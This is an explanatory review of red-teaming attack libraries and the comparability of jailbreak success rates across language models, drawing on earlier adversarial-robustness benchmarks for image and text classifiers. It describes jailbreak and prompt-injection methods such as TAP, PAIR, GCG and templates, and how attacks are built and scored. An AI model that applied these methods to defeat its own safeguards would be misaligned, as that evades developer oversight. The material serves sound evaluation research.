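# Modular attack libraries and the comparability of red-teaming results across AI models

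## What attack libraries do and what a fair comparison requires

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Developers and outside researchers red-team large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and much of that work concerns two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to comply with a request that its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, note that jailbreaks usually seek content that is dangerous to the public, while prompt injections usually target particular people, for example by leaking their data or deleting their files.

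Testers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that the test counts as achieved. A model with an ASR of 10% looks safer than one with an ASR of 40%.

An attack library is software that provides attacks as separate, reusable parts with a common interface. Two well-known open-source examples, garak and PyRIT, are meant for practitioners who test systems. HarmBench comes from research, and *AMT-X* (2026) reports that it standardised evaluation across 18 attack methods and 33 models. *OpenRT* (2026) describes a newer library with 37 jailbreak methods, some of which use images as well as text. With any of these libraries, a tester can run the same attack on ten models and compare the success rates. Whether those rates show which models are safer depends on what they measure.

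### One request through a library

Suppose a chatbot's operator has told it never to name the colour written on a sealed card. The attack goal is to make the chatbot name the colour.

Each goal is one line in a dataset of perhaps 100. A transformation changes the goal's form but not its aim, for instance by translating it or setting it inside a story. The search procedure then determines which versions go to the model and what happens after a refusal. A simple search sends one version once and stops. Another kind produces random variants until one works or the budget runs out. A third passes the refusal to a second language model, which rewrites the request for another try. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a library that uses the same loop of attacker model, target and judge for conversations that backtrack, branching trees of candidate prompts, and repeated sampling.

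The target is the chatbot together with its settings and any filters around it. It returns a response, and a judge (a person, a fixed rule or another model) compares the response with the original request. The attack succeeds if the response names the right colour. A crude judge that checks only for a refusal would also wrongly count a general paragraph about colours as a success.

The library then stores the result. In OpenRT, the record holds the original request, the disguised version, the model's response, the conversation so far, the amount of computing used, and whether the attack succeeded. After running all 100 goals, the library counts the successes. If the attack succeeded on 31, the ASR is 31%.

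That figure is a share of goals, not messages. If a search sends twenty versions of the colour request and only the last one gets the colour, it scores one success out of one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the common rule that a goal counts as achieved if any response within the allowed number of attempts passes the judge. More attempts therefore give an attack more chances to succeed, even though the model hasn't changed.

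A tester can replace any one of these components and leave the rest unchanged. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), which covers privacy attacks on language models that run across several machines, sets out three rules for doing this. A new attack added to an existing comparison must use the same inputs and outputs as the old ones. Any change to the set of attacks or the scoring rule must get a new version number, so that earlier results can still be interpreted. Testers must not count a crash as a failed attack, which is an easy mistake to make when a script records the results unattended.

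### The case for shared parts

Before such libraries existed, most attacks were implemented in the code that their inventors released with a paper, and many still are. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty in comparing results to this fragmentation, because separate implementations contain bugs, split the same datasets differently and leave their judging criteria unstated. It presents a toolbox of four modules (datasets, models, attacks and evaluation) that exchange data in fixed formats and log every setting another team would need to repeat the run. The position paper *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly calls for standard benchmarks and shared leaderboards.

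Attack libraries save a lot of labour. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn 30 published attacks into modules for a single library, taking 28 minutes per attack on average. The agents could consult the original code for 22 attacks and had only the text of the paper for the other eight. Shared infrastructure made up 82.5% of the code behind a typical module. Under each paper's own settings, the rebuilt attacks scored on average 0.26 percentage points above the published rates, but overshoots and undershoots cancel in that average. The mean absolute gap was 5.7 points, and individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 above it. Even so, the team could then run all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge, which few groups would attempt from 30 separate repositories.

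Libraries also make it easy to detect flawed comparisons. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) showed that the ranking of jailbreak methods changes with the number of calls each method may make to the target. They took nine of their eleven attacks from OpenRT. Without a common interface, they would have had no practical way to count calls the same way for each attack.

### What a success rate estimates

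*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by Microsoft researchers for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, gives the most careful account of when two success rates can be compared. Its argument is based on a formal description of the procedure.

The target is L, with settings φ. These include the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words) and the limit on length. Given a base request P, the target produces a response R = L(P; φ). A transformation τ turns P into a disguised request τ(P). Leaving the request as it stands also counts as a transformation, and gives the baseline. The judge J reads the response and the base request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. For n requests with one attempt at each, the success rate is

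ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ); φ); Pᵢ)

A jailbreaking method, 𝒯, is the process that builds the transformations. It starts from (L₀, D₀, J₀): a model on which to develop the attack, a set of requests to develop it with, and a judge to score attempts during development. None of these has to match the final test. L₀ may be the target or some other model. D₀ may include the test requests, in which case the attack is developed on the same requests used to evaluate it. J₀ may be the final judge or a substitute that is cheaper to run. Two teams can therefore report results for the same named method and differ on all three.

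Now for what the number means. If 31 of 100 requests succeed, the 31% is a plain fact about those runs. The statement that one model is more vulnerable than another goes further. It covers requests that nobody sent and responses that the model happened not to generate. Behind the observed rate there is an underlying probability, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability, α. In the simplest case,

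α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P); φ); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from 𝒟

Statisticians call such a target quantity an estimand, and the observed rate an estimate of it. The criterion s is the true standard of success, meaning the verdict an infallible expert would give, which the judge J approximates. The distribution 𝒟 is the population of harmful requests the tester cares about, and the dataset D is a sample from it.

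These two elements and the conditions C make up a probabilistic threat model, M = (s, 𝒟, C). C covers everything about the attacker's position: access, knowledge, budget, and whether the attack was built on the target or elsewhere. A rule for combining repeated attempts at one goal then determines the exact formula for α. Two tests that differ in any of these respects estimate different probabilities, even if both report the result as "ASR".

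### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues explain their conditions using the example of a medical trial. After three years, 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive, compared with 65% of those on a new one. Survival in the trial is higher with the new treatment, but to claim that the treatment is better, one must also infer from the people in the trial to future patients, and judge that three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost.

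Suppose next that the researchers had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old. Nobody would accept their conclusion, however many patients they had enrolled, because the two figures measure different things. The paper argues that comparisons of success rates in red teaming commonly make the equivalent mistake. In one of its examples, a study allowed one attack 392 responses per request and the other only one.

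Their condition against this error is conceptual coherence, which requires that comparing the estimands would support the claim in question. This excludes mismatched quantities, as well as matching quantities that have no bearing on the claim. For example, a tester could define unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", measure it precisely on two models and learn nothing about their safety.

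The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each estimate reflects the quantity it is meant to measure. The requests in the dataset have to be harmful in the sense the tester intends, and the judge's verdicts have to match the true criterion for a successful attack. If the judge makes more mistakes on one model's style of response than on another's, two equally safe models can appear to differ in safety, and standardising the set-up does not remove that error.

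Chouldechova et al. call the two conditions sufficient for a meaningful comparison of success rates, and they describe comparable estimands as necessary as well. They treat sampling error as an easier problem because confidence intervals account for it, though not for a mismatch. With 100 requests and a true rate near one third, the observed rate falls within about nine points of the true rate in 95% of tests. Their position has softened since the workshop version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), which argued that testers generally should not compare success rates across time, settings or systems.

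Red teaming whose only purpose is to find failures doesn't have to meet the two conditions, which apply only to comparisons. A tester who makes a chatbot reveal the colour on the card has proved that it can happen. The developer can fix the flaw without knowing how often the attack succeeds, how many attempts the tester needed, or whether the same attack would have failed on another model.

### Static, generic, adaptive and transfer attacks

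For the conditions C, it matters a good deal how an attacker uses the target. Nasr and colleagues, writing about defences, distinguish three main kinds of attack. A static attack uses inputs fixed before anyone touched the target, typically a published list of prompts that worked on earlier models. A generic search attack uses the target's responses to improve its inputs, but follows a procedure that nobody designed for this target. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the strategy itself, studying how the particular model or defence works, choosing or modifying a method to get around it, and putting serious effort into making that method succeed.

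The word "adaptive" can be confusing because papers use it differently. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses it for multi-turn attacks that take feedback from earlier turns, but these may count only as generic search in the scheme of Nasr and colleagues. The stricter usage of Nasr and colleagues is better for comparing models, because an off-the-shelf search can respond to every refusal and still be the wrong search for the target.

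Any of these categories can include transfer attacks, which an attacker develops on one model and then uses on another, so that L₀ differs from L. Attackers do this when a method needs access that the target does not provide. White-box access lets an attacker see a model's internal weights and calculate which changes to a prompt will help, while black-box access shows only the model's outputs. If someone builds a prompt on an open model and sends it unchanged to a closed one, the closed model faces a static attack, however much computation went into the prompt. A low success rate may then mean that the target is robust, or only that it differs from the model on which the attacker developed the prompt.

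Attack budgets are harder to define for language than for images. Researchers who attacked image classifiers could limit how much each attack changed the original picture, which put every attack under the same constraint. *AdversariaLLM* points out that text has no natural equivalent, since a realistic attacker can type almost anything. Testers can instead limit effort, measured in queries, time or floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer).

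### Three meanings of "the same test"

A tester who says that two models took the same test may mean one of three things. Both models may have received identical inputs. They may instead have faced the same procedure with the same budget, in which case the inputs diverge as soon as the models respond differently. Or each model may have faced the strongest attack anyone could find for it, in which case the procedures can differ as well. All three are defensible ideas of fairness, and each sets a different α.

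They can also change how the same models rank. He et al. tested three commercial models on 100 harmful requests, using one judge and at most 20 calls to the target per request. The figures below are success rates in per cent. CodeAttack is a set of eight fixed templates. ReNeLLM and TAP are searches in which a helper model rewrites the request. He et al. assembled ReCode from parts of earlier attacks.

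| What both models have in common | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical inputs (CodeAttack) | 33 | 11 | 11 |
| Identical search and budget (ReNeLLM) | 31 | 54 | 21 |
| Identical search and budget (TAP) | 50 | 12 | 43 |
| Strongest attack among those tried | 85 (ReCode) | 80 (ReCode) | 57 (ReCode without one component) |

On fixed templates, GPT-5 looks three times as vulnerable as Gemini. Two search attacks with the same limit on calls give opposite rankings: GPT-5 looks much more vulnerable than Gemini under TAP, but less vulnerable under ReNeLLM. Under the strongest attack in the study, the two models are five points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce on 100 requests, and both look far more vulnerable than either did on the templates. So even when every model faces an identical procedure, each rate describes one model under that procedure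 and may be a poor guide to how the model would fare against other attackers.

Claude's highest figure came from ReCode without its code-style framing, one of the attack's layers of disguise, whereas the full version did better on the other two models. Testing all three models with only the full attack would have given Claude a figure of 46%, eleven points below its highest.

The choice of attack can also change which of two versions of a single model looks safer. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a version that had received extra safety training. They ran three attacks for ten steps each on 200 requests and repeated everything with ten random seeds. A white-box attack called GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, succeeded on 36% of requests for the ordinary model and 67% for the safety-trained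 one. PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the prompt, succeeded on 98% and 75% respectively, and ready-made templates on 86% and 83%. Someone who ran only GCG would conclude that safety training had made the model nearly twice as vulnerable. Comparing the highest success rate against each model leads to the opposite conclusion, with 98% for the ordinary model (from PAIR) and 83% for the safety-trained one (from the templates).

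Attacks given the same budget can also use very different amounts of computation. In that study, one step of GCG ran 128 candidate strings through the model, while a template step sent a single request. To succeed on half of the requests to the safety-trained model, GCG needed about 189 trillion floating-point operations per request and the templates about 24.5 trillion. Counting only calls to the target leaves out calls to helper models. Under the 20-call limit of He and colleagues, ReNeLLM also called its helper model about 26 times per request when it attacked GPT-5 and 19 times when it attacked Gemini.

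Changing the test does not always change the order in which models rank. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the results by three methods. The ranking of the attacks changed drastically with the scoring method, but Vicuna-7B had the highest overall attack success rate under all three. When one model is much weaker than the others, most reasonable tests will probably show it. Rankings are less reliable when models are similar in overall robustness or weak in different places, which is when people most want a ranking.

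What a comparison must hold constant depends on the claim. Identical inputs suit a developer who wants to check that last month's fixes still work. They are a poor guide to relative safety once a developer has trained a model on the published prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues use this kind of contamination to show that repeating a procedure is not sufficient for a valid comparison, and they argue that it is not necessary either. For example, comparing toxic speech in English and French in Canada requires one definition of toxicity but different test materials for each language. By the same reasoning, two models can fairly face different attacks if both attackers have the same aim, access and resources under the threat model.

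It is hard to check the resources behind an attack. The strongest attack found so far is only a lower bound on the strongest possible attack, and how close it comes depends on the attackers' skill and time. If a team spends a week on one model and an afternoon on its competitor, the difference in success rates partly reflects the difference in effort. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, and they warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences.

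## Earlier attack suites for image and text classifiers

Researchers spent years attacking classifiers before they turned to chatbots. A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship" for a photograph. For image classifiers, researchers developed a standard suite of attacks whose results are reasonably comparable across models. Much of what made this possible is specific to images, and researchers had trouble applying the same approach to text.

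### Adversarial images and the pixel limit

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person sees no difference. The attacker starts from an image x with the correct label y and looks for a change δ such that the classifier gives x + δ some other label. Without a limit on δ the task would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a ship. Researchers therefore cap the size of the change, using a measure called an L-p norm:

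‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε

Each δᵢ is the change to one colour value of one pixel. With p = 2, the norm is ordinary straight-line distance, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. As p grows towards infinity, the norm approaches the size of the largest single change. The most common test uses this limit on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change every value in the picture by up to 8.

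For a given photograph, the cap sets which altered pictures are allowed, regardless of the attacker's method or the classifier. A program can check whether an attack succeeded, without human judgment, by confirming that the change is within the cap and that the label is wrong. This relies on ε being small enough that the correct label stays the same, which is why researchers keep to a few conventional values.

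The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is intractable in general, even for single-layer networks, so testers estimate it by running attacks. An attack that fails on an image may have missed a change that would have worked, so the estimate is an upper bound, and a stronger attack lowers it. Because all attacks are limited to the same permitted changes, testers can also combine them and count an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds.

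### AutoAttack

Most attacks on images use the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change to each pixel on the classifier's loss, a number that measures its error. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the image to increase the loss. If a step exceeds the limit on how much the image may differ from the original, PGD moves the image back within that limit. The attacker has to choose the step size and the loss formula. With poor choices, the attack stalls and a weak classifier looks robust.

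Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a suite called AutoAttack to take these choices away from the tester. It has four parts:

- A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best picture so far.
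- The same procedure with a new loss, described below, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which also uses gradients but looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It sees only the classifier's scores for each class and uses no gradients.

The new loss deals with a common failure. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A developer can cause this by accident, because multiplying all the class scores by 1,000 leaves every label unchanged but wipes out the gradient. In its basic form, Croce and Hein's alternative is

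DLR = −(z_y − highest score among the wrong classes) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 now changes nothing, because the factor cancels. On one defended CIFAR-10 model, self-adjusting PGD left a robust accuracy of 79.67% with the usual loss and 41.16% with the new one.

Croce and Hein used the same settings throughout, with 100 steps per run for the gradient attacks and 5,000 queries for Square Attack. They retested 49 deterministic classifiers from recent papers and found lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models, and 30 points for eight of those. The remaining model scored 0.03 points above its published figure, which its developers had obtained with an attack that required far more computation. Robust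 accuracy also fell in all nine results for randomised classifiers, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

The retest changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the one with the highest published score (68.7%) dropped to 36.45%, which put it seventeenth. A well-known model from 2018 with a published score of 47.04% dropped only to 44.04% and finished ahead of it.

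None of the four attacks would have been reliable alone. At their worst, PGD with the usual loss was 89 points short of the best attack on the same model, Square Attack was 70 points short, and FAB was 59. PGD with the new loss was always less than 12 points short. The attacks are mostly weak on different models, so their combined result is much more reliable than that of any single attack. For one model trained on handwritten digits, a mathematical proof guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%, which is therefore within one point of the true value.

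### RobustBench and the defences it leaves out

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues run the suite on each submitted model themselves, with a fixed cap on perturbation size for each dataset. By 2021 they had published more than 120 evaluations, and *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind.

The leaderboard excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers with a random element, and classifiers that run an optimisation procedure each time they label an image. Such designs often defeat gradient attacks without making the model much harder to fool, and Croce and colleagues knew of no standard test that works for all of them. They preferred a reliable ranking of fewer models to one open to all, and acknowledged that the restriction may bias the leaderboard.

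AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some models that meet the rules. One uses an activation function called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack found 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks, even though it has less information. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points below what the gradient attacks reached.

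For cases like this, the leaderboard has a second column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other attack. Outsiders can submit results from attacks they designed for one particular model. This is fair because the cap makes a custom attack and the standard suite both give upper bounds on the same quantity, so the lower figure replaces the higher one regardless of how much work went into it.

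For the top three CIFAR-10 models in 2021, the two columns differed by at most 0.06 points. That is encouraging, though the lower figures came from the developers' own tests, which added another standard attack to AutoAttack. The 2018 model mentioned above provides better evidence because many researchers have attacked it over the years. The best and second-best attacks on it were only 0.03 points apart.

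The comparison is still narrow. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, where an attacker may not respect a limit on pixel changes. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the benchmark measures its estimand well, but a claim about security in real use would need a different estimand.

### Attacks redesigned for each defence

RobustBench excludes the models for which a standard suite is least trustworthy. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. Each defence's developers claimed it could withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of these completely and one partly, using attacks that stayed within the limits the developers had set.

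One of the seven, thermometer encoding, shows how gradients become uninformative. It replaces each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a row of digits that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.67 changes neither the digits nor the classifier's output. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and an attacker who relies on it would wrongly conclude that small changes have no effect. Yet a move from 0.69 to 0.71 flips a digit, and many such flips across a picture can change the label.

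Athalye and colleagues got around this by using two versions of the encoding. They ran each picture through the real one to get the classifier's response, but calculated the gradient as if the digits rose smoothly. The resulting directions are slightly wrong but good enough to follow over many steps. The encoded model's accuracy fell from 50% under the developers' own attack to zero under the new one. A second version, which the developers had also trained on adversarial images, fell from 80% to 30%. Training on adversarial images without the encoding gives about 50%, so the encoding had made the model easier to attack.

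Adversarial images built on a different model had reduced the second version's accuracy to 67%, while the developers' direct attack, with full access, had left it at 80%. This was a warning sign, because more information shouldn't make an attacker weaker. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs, and researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of them as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that this is a mistake because the five signs do not cover every case.

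By 2020 most developers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks before publishing, but these tests were not very effective. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all 13 defences they examined from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been tested this way. They found that developers commonly reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out what kind of attack the new defence required.

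Their attack on k-winners-take-all was simple. The activation function makes the loss jump about so sharply that the gradient at any one point is useless, so they averaged it over 20,000 random points around the picture. On a version of the model for which the developers claimed 50.0%, accuracy fell to 0.16%. (AutoAttack's 18.50% was for a different network with the same defence.)

Tramèr and colleagues at first expected another defence to hold. It pairs a classifier with a separate detector for each class, so if the classifier labels a picture "ship", the ship detector can reject it. The defence's developers had tested it with an attack that raised the scores of detectors for wrong classes in general, although only the detector for the predicted label matters. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques to target one wrong label at a time, and robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

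AutoAttack had covered four of the same 13 defences, but on two of them it succeeded only partly, whereas Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely. It also does not apply directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious images. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because for any known attack a developer can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that automates part of the job by assembling a suite from AutoAttack's components, but it chooses among existing attacks and does not invent new ones for unfamiliar defences.

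Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and Tramèr and colleagues accept existing attacks as a sanity check, so the two sides disagree less than they may seem to. A standard suite seems to work well for comparing models with familiar designs. But when a developer claims that a new mechanism makes a model robust, a good score on the suite is weak evidence until someone has tried to defeat that specific mechanism.

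### Text classifiers and the missing norm

For text, *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) went further in dividing attacks into parts, building every attack from four components. The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded, for instance by checking whether the label has changed. The transformation proposes edits, such as replacing words with synonyms. The constraints reject edits that alter the text too much, and the search method decides which of the remaining edits to try. In one example from the paper, a classifier is 99% confident that "Perfect performance by the actor" is positive. After an attack swaps "perfect" for "spotless", the classifier is almost certain that the sentence is negative.

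The library included 16 published attacks in this form. Researchers could now change one component and keep the others fixed. Earlier papers had often introduced new search methods together with new constraints, so nobody could tell which had raised the success rate.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, used TextAttack to vary only the search procedure. They attacked two kinds of classifier on three datasets: Yelp reviews, film reviews, and sentence pairs for which the model must judge how one sentence bears on the other. For each dataset they tried three search spaces, each combining a synonym source with a set of constraints. The table shows results for attacks with no query limit on BERT, a language model then widely used for classification. Each cell gives the lowest and highest success rates (%) among ten search procedures.

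| Dataset | Synonyms from word embeddings | Synonyms from HowNet | Synonyms from WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 30–47 | 72–97 | 54–75 |
| Film reviews | 17–22 | 49–82 | 53–66 |
| Sentence pairs | 18–20 | 68–89 | 46–53 |

Yoo and colleagues describe the effect of the search method as modest, and the choice of search space mattered more. In every row of their results, the worst search method using HowNet or WordNet synonyms beat the best one using synonyms from word embeddings, which came with the strictest limits on changes in meaning. A paper that introduced a poor search method together with a generous synonym list could easily have reported the result as an advance in search.

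The searches also differed greatly in how many queries they needed. The most successful one, particle swarm optimisation, used on average 6.3 times as many as a wide beam search, and its success rate was 1.2% higher. The best method depended on the number of queries allowed and on the model under attack, so even this controlled comparison did not produce a single ranking for all purposes.

Constraints replace the pixel limit in text attacks, but they are much less satisfactory because readers can always tell two different sentences apart. Someone has to decide how much change in meaning is acceptable. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined edits that had been counted as successes for two leading attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. In one case, TextFooler had changed a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly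 sappy motorbike". Human judges rated whether the edits preserved the meaning on a five-point scale, where 4 meant they agreed that it had been preserved. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70.

The team then used human ratings to find similarity thresholds at which readers did agree, added a grammar checker, and ran TextFooler's search again on five datasets. Its success rate fell from between 85.0% and 95.1% to between 5.3% and 14.8%. Most of the difference came from the threshold on how similar a replacement word must be to the original. When the team removed only that threshold, the success rate rose to between 52.9% and 87.1%. The classifiers and the search were the same throughout, so whether the classifiers appeared nearly defenceless or fairly robust depended on the standard for an acceptable edit.

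TextFooler's developers had reported that it succeeded more often than GeneticAttack, but GeneticAttack's search did better when Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints on film reviews. With the loose constraints, it succeeded on 95.0% of 1,000 examples, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler's. With the strict constraints, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GeneticAttack's search also needed over 40 times as many queries as TextFooler's.

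### What chatbot tests lack

Three conditions made the image results comparable, and a chatbot test has none of them in full.

Image attackers choose from a bounded set of inputs. For chatbots, testers instead set budgets that limit only the attacker's effort, so two attacks with equal budgets may explore quite different kinds of prompt. Testers can therefore no longer compare a custom attack's result directly with the standard one unless they have first shown that both attacks fit the same threat model.

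A program can check exactly whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded, by testing whether the label changed and whether the change to the image stayed within a set limit. For text classifiers, a program could still check the label, but not whether the altered sentence kept its meaning. A chatbot's open-ended answer has no label to check, so the success rate depends entirely on a fallible judge.

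Finally, strong attacks on images take little computation. Pixel values vary almost continuously and the attacker has the gradient, so a few hundred steps can produce a strong attack. AutoAttack could cover all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which reduces sampling error to about one percentage point. Words are discrete, and a 20-word sentence with ten possible substitutes for each word has more than 600 billion billion variants. Some of the searches that Yoo and colleagues ran against BERT used over 60,000 queries per success. The developers of commercial chatbots also usually withhold the weights, so attackers can't compute the gradient. Nasr and colleagues later broke defences for language models too, using attacks designed for them, but those attacks took far more work per target than a run of AutoAttack.

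## How the main toolkits divide an attack into parts

TextAttack built every attack on a text classifier from the same four components, so researchers could replace the search method and keep everything else. Toolkits for chatbots differ in where they split an attack, and they sometimes use the same word for different parts. As a result, two testers who both report changing only the attack may have changed different things.

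### Eight vocabularies

Some toolkits, such as NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT and the open-source promptfoo, are mainly for people who test products. OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide directs developers to promptfoo. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a general framework for evaluating language models. It has no component reserved for attacks, so a tester writes an attack as a "solver", Inspect's word for code that works through a task with the model.

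Researchers built HarmBench, EasyJailbreak, OpenRT and AdversariaLLM to compare attacks and models. *HarmBench* (2024) sets out three steps: an attack method turns each harmful "behaviour" into test cases, the target model responds to them, and a classifier decides whether each response shows the behaviour. *EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2024) divides the attack method itself into four parts. A selector picks the most promising candidate prompts, a mutator rewrites them, a constraint removes rewrites that are bound to fail, and an evaluator judges the responses.

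These are the product-testing toolkits' names for each function:

| Function | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | intent, or a probe's fixed goal | objective | plugin | sample |
| Transformation | probe, buff | converter | strategy | solver |
| Search | probe | attack | strategy | solver |
| Target | generator | target | target | model |
| Judge | detector | scorer | evaluation engine | scorer |
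| Aggregation | evaluator | scenario | results report | metric |
| Record keeping | report log, hit log | memory | results report | log |

And these are the research toolkits' names:

| Function | HarmBench | EasyJailbreak | OpenRT | AdversariaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | behaviour | query | dataset | dataset |
| Transformation | red-teaming method | mutator | attack | attack |
| Search | red-teaming method | selector, mutator, constraint | attack | attack |
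| Target | target LLM | target model | model | model |
| Judge | classifier | evaluator | judge | judge |
| Aggregation | success-rate formula | report | evaluator | evaluation module |
| Record keeping | test cases and completions | report | attack result | attack result |

An "evaluator" judges single responses in EasyJailbreak but totals the verdicts in garak and OpenRT. A "generator" in garak is the system under attack, not the source of the attacks. In PyRIT, an "attack" runs the other components, and the converters are separate. In OpenRT and AdversariaLLM, the attack includes both the disguise and the search, so a tester can easily swap one whole attack for another but must edit code to change only the search.

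EasyJailbreak's finer division suits some attacks better than others. TAP, which grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, uses a selector, a constraint and an evaluator, but eight of the 12 attacks that Zhou and colleagues list have no selector. ICA, which prompts the target with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, has only an evaluator because it involves no search.

Parts with the same name may include different things in different toolkits. *AdversariaLLM* assumes that any defences are built into the model. A garak target can be a bare model or a complete application with filters and tools. A low success rate in garak may therefore be due to a filter, and a tester who wants to compare models has to remove the filter or use the same one for every model.

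Requests can also vary between targets. Each Promptfoo plugin writes adversarial inputs for one type of vulnerability, such as leaks of personal data. According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* guide, testers should describe the system's purpose to guide the writing. This makes the inputs more relevant to each application, but the same plugin will then send different requests to a banking assistant and a medical one.

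The toolkits also differ in what they record. AdversariaLLM stores the exact sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) at every step of an attack, and it separates the computation used to find a prompt from the computation used to sample responses to it. OpenRT isolates crashes so that one error does not stop a run, but its published procedure then stores the crashed attack as unsuccessful, which will make a model look safer if its interface fails more often than another's. LLM-Attack Suite warns against this practice.

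### garak's probes and intents

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled *garak* on Nmap, a program that sends packets to machines on a network and analyses the replies. In garak, a probe sends prompts to a generator, and a detector analyses the responses. The generator can be anything that returns text, even a system with no language model.

In garak, a probe supplies prompts meant to bring out one kind of failure. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* page. If switched on, buffs replace each prompt with one or more variants, such as a paraphrase or an encoded version. The generator answers each prompt five times by default, and detectors check every answer. The harness manages this sequence, usually one probe at a time, using the detectors specified in each probe. An evaluator then calculates the failure rate. One log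 records every attempt, and a separate hit log records only those that made the target fail.

Detectors range from simple to fairly elaborate. The detector for a well-known family of role-play jailbreaks looks for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken" in the response. Another detects invented software packages by checking whether the packages a model recommends exist in a public registry. Others are trained classifiers, such as those for toxic language. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a detector based on fixed phrases finds one known failure and does not generalise to new ones.

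Probes vary just as much. Many send a fixed list of prompts in order, which Derczynski and colleagues say can make an audit brittle. They therefore added a probe in which a second model, trained on dialogues that had made models fail, converses with the target. Each design counts as one probe, although the first is a static attack and the second is a generic search.

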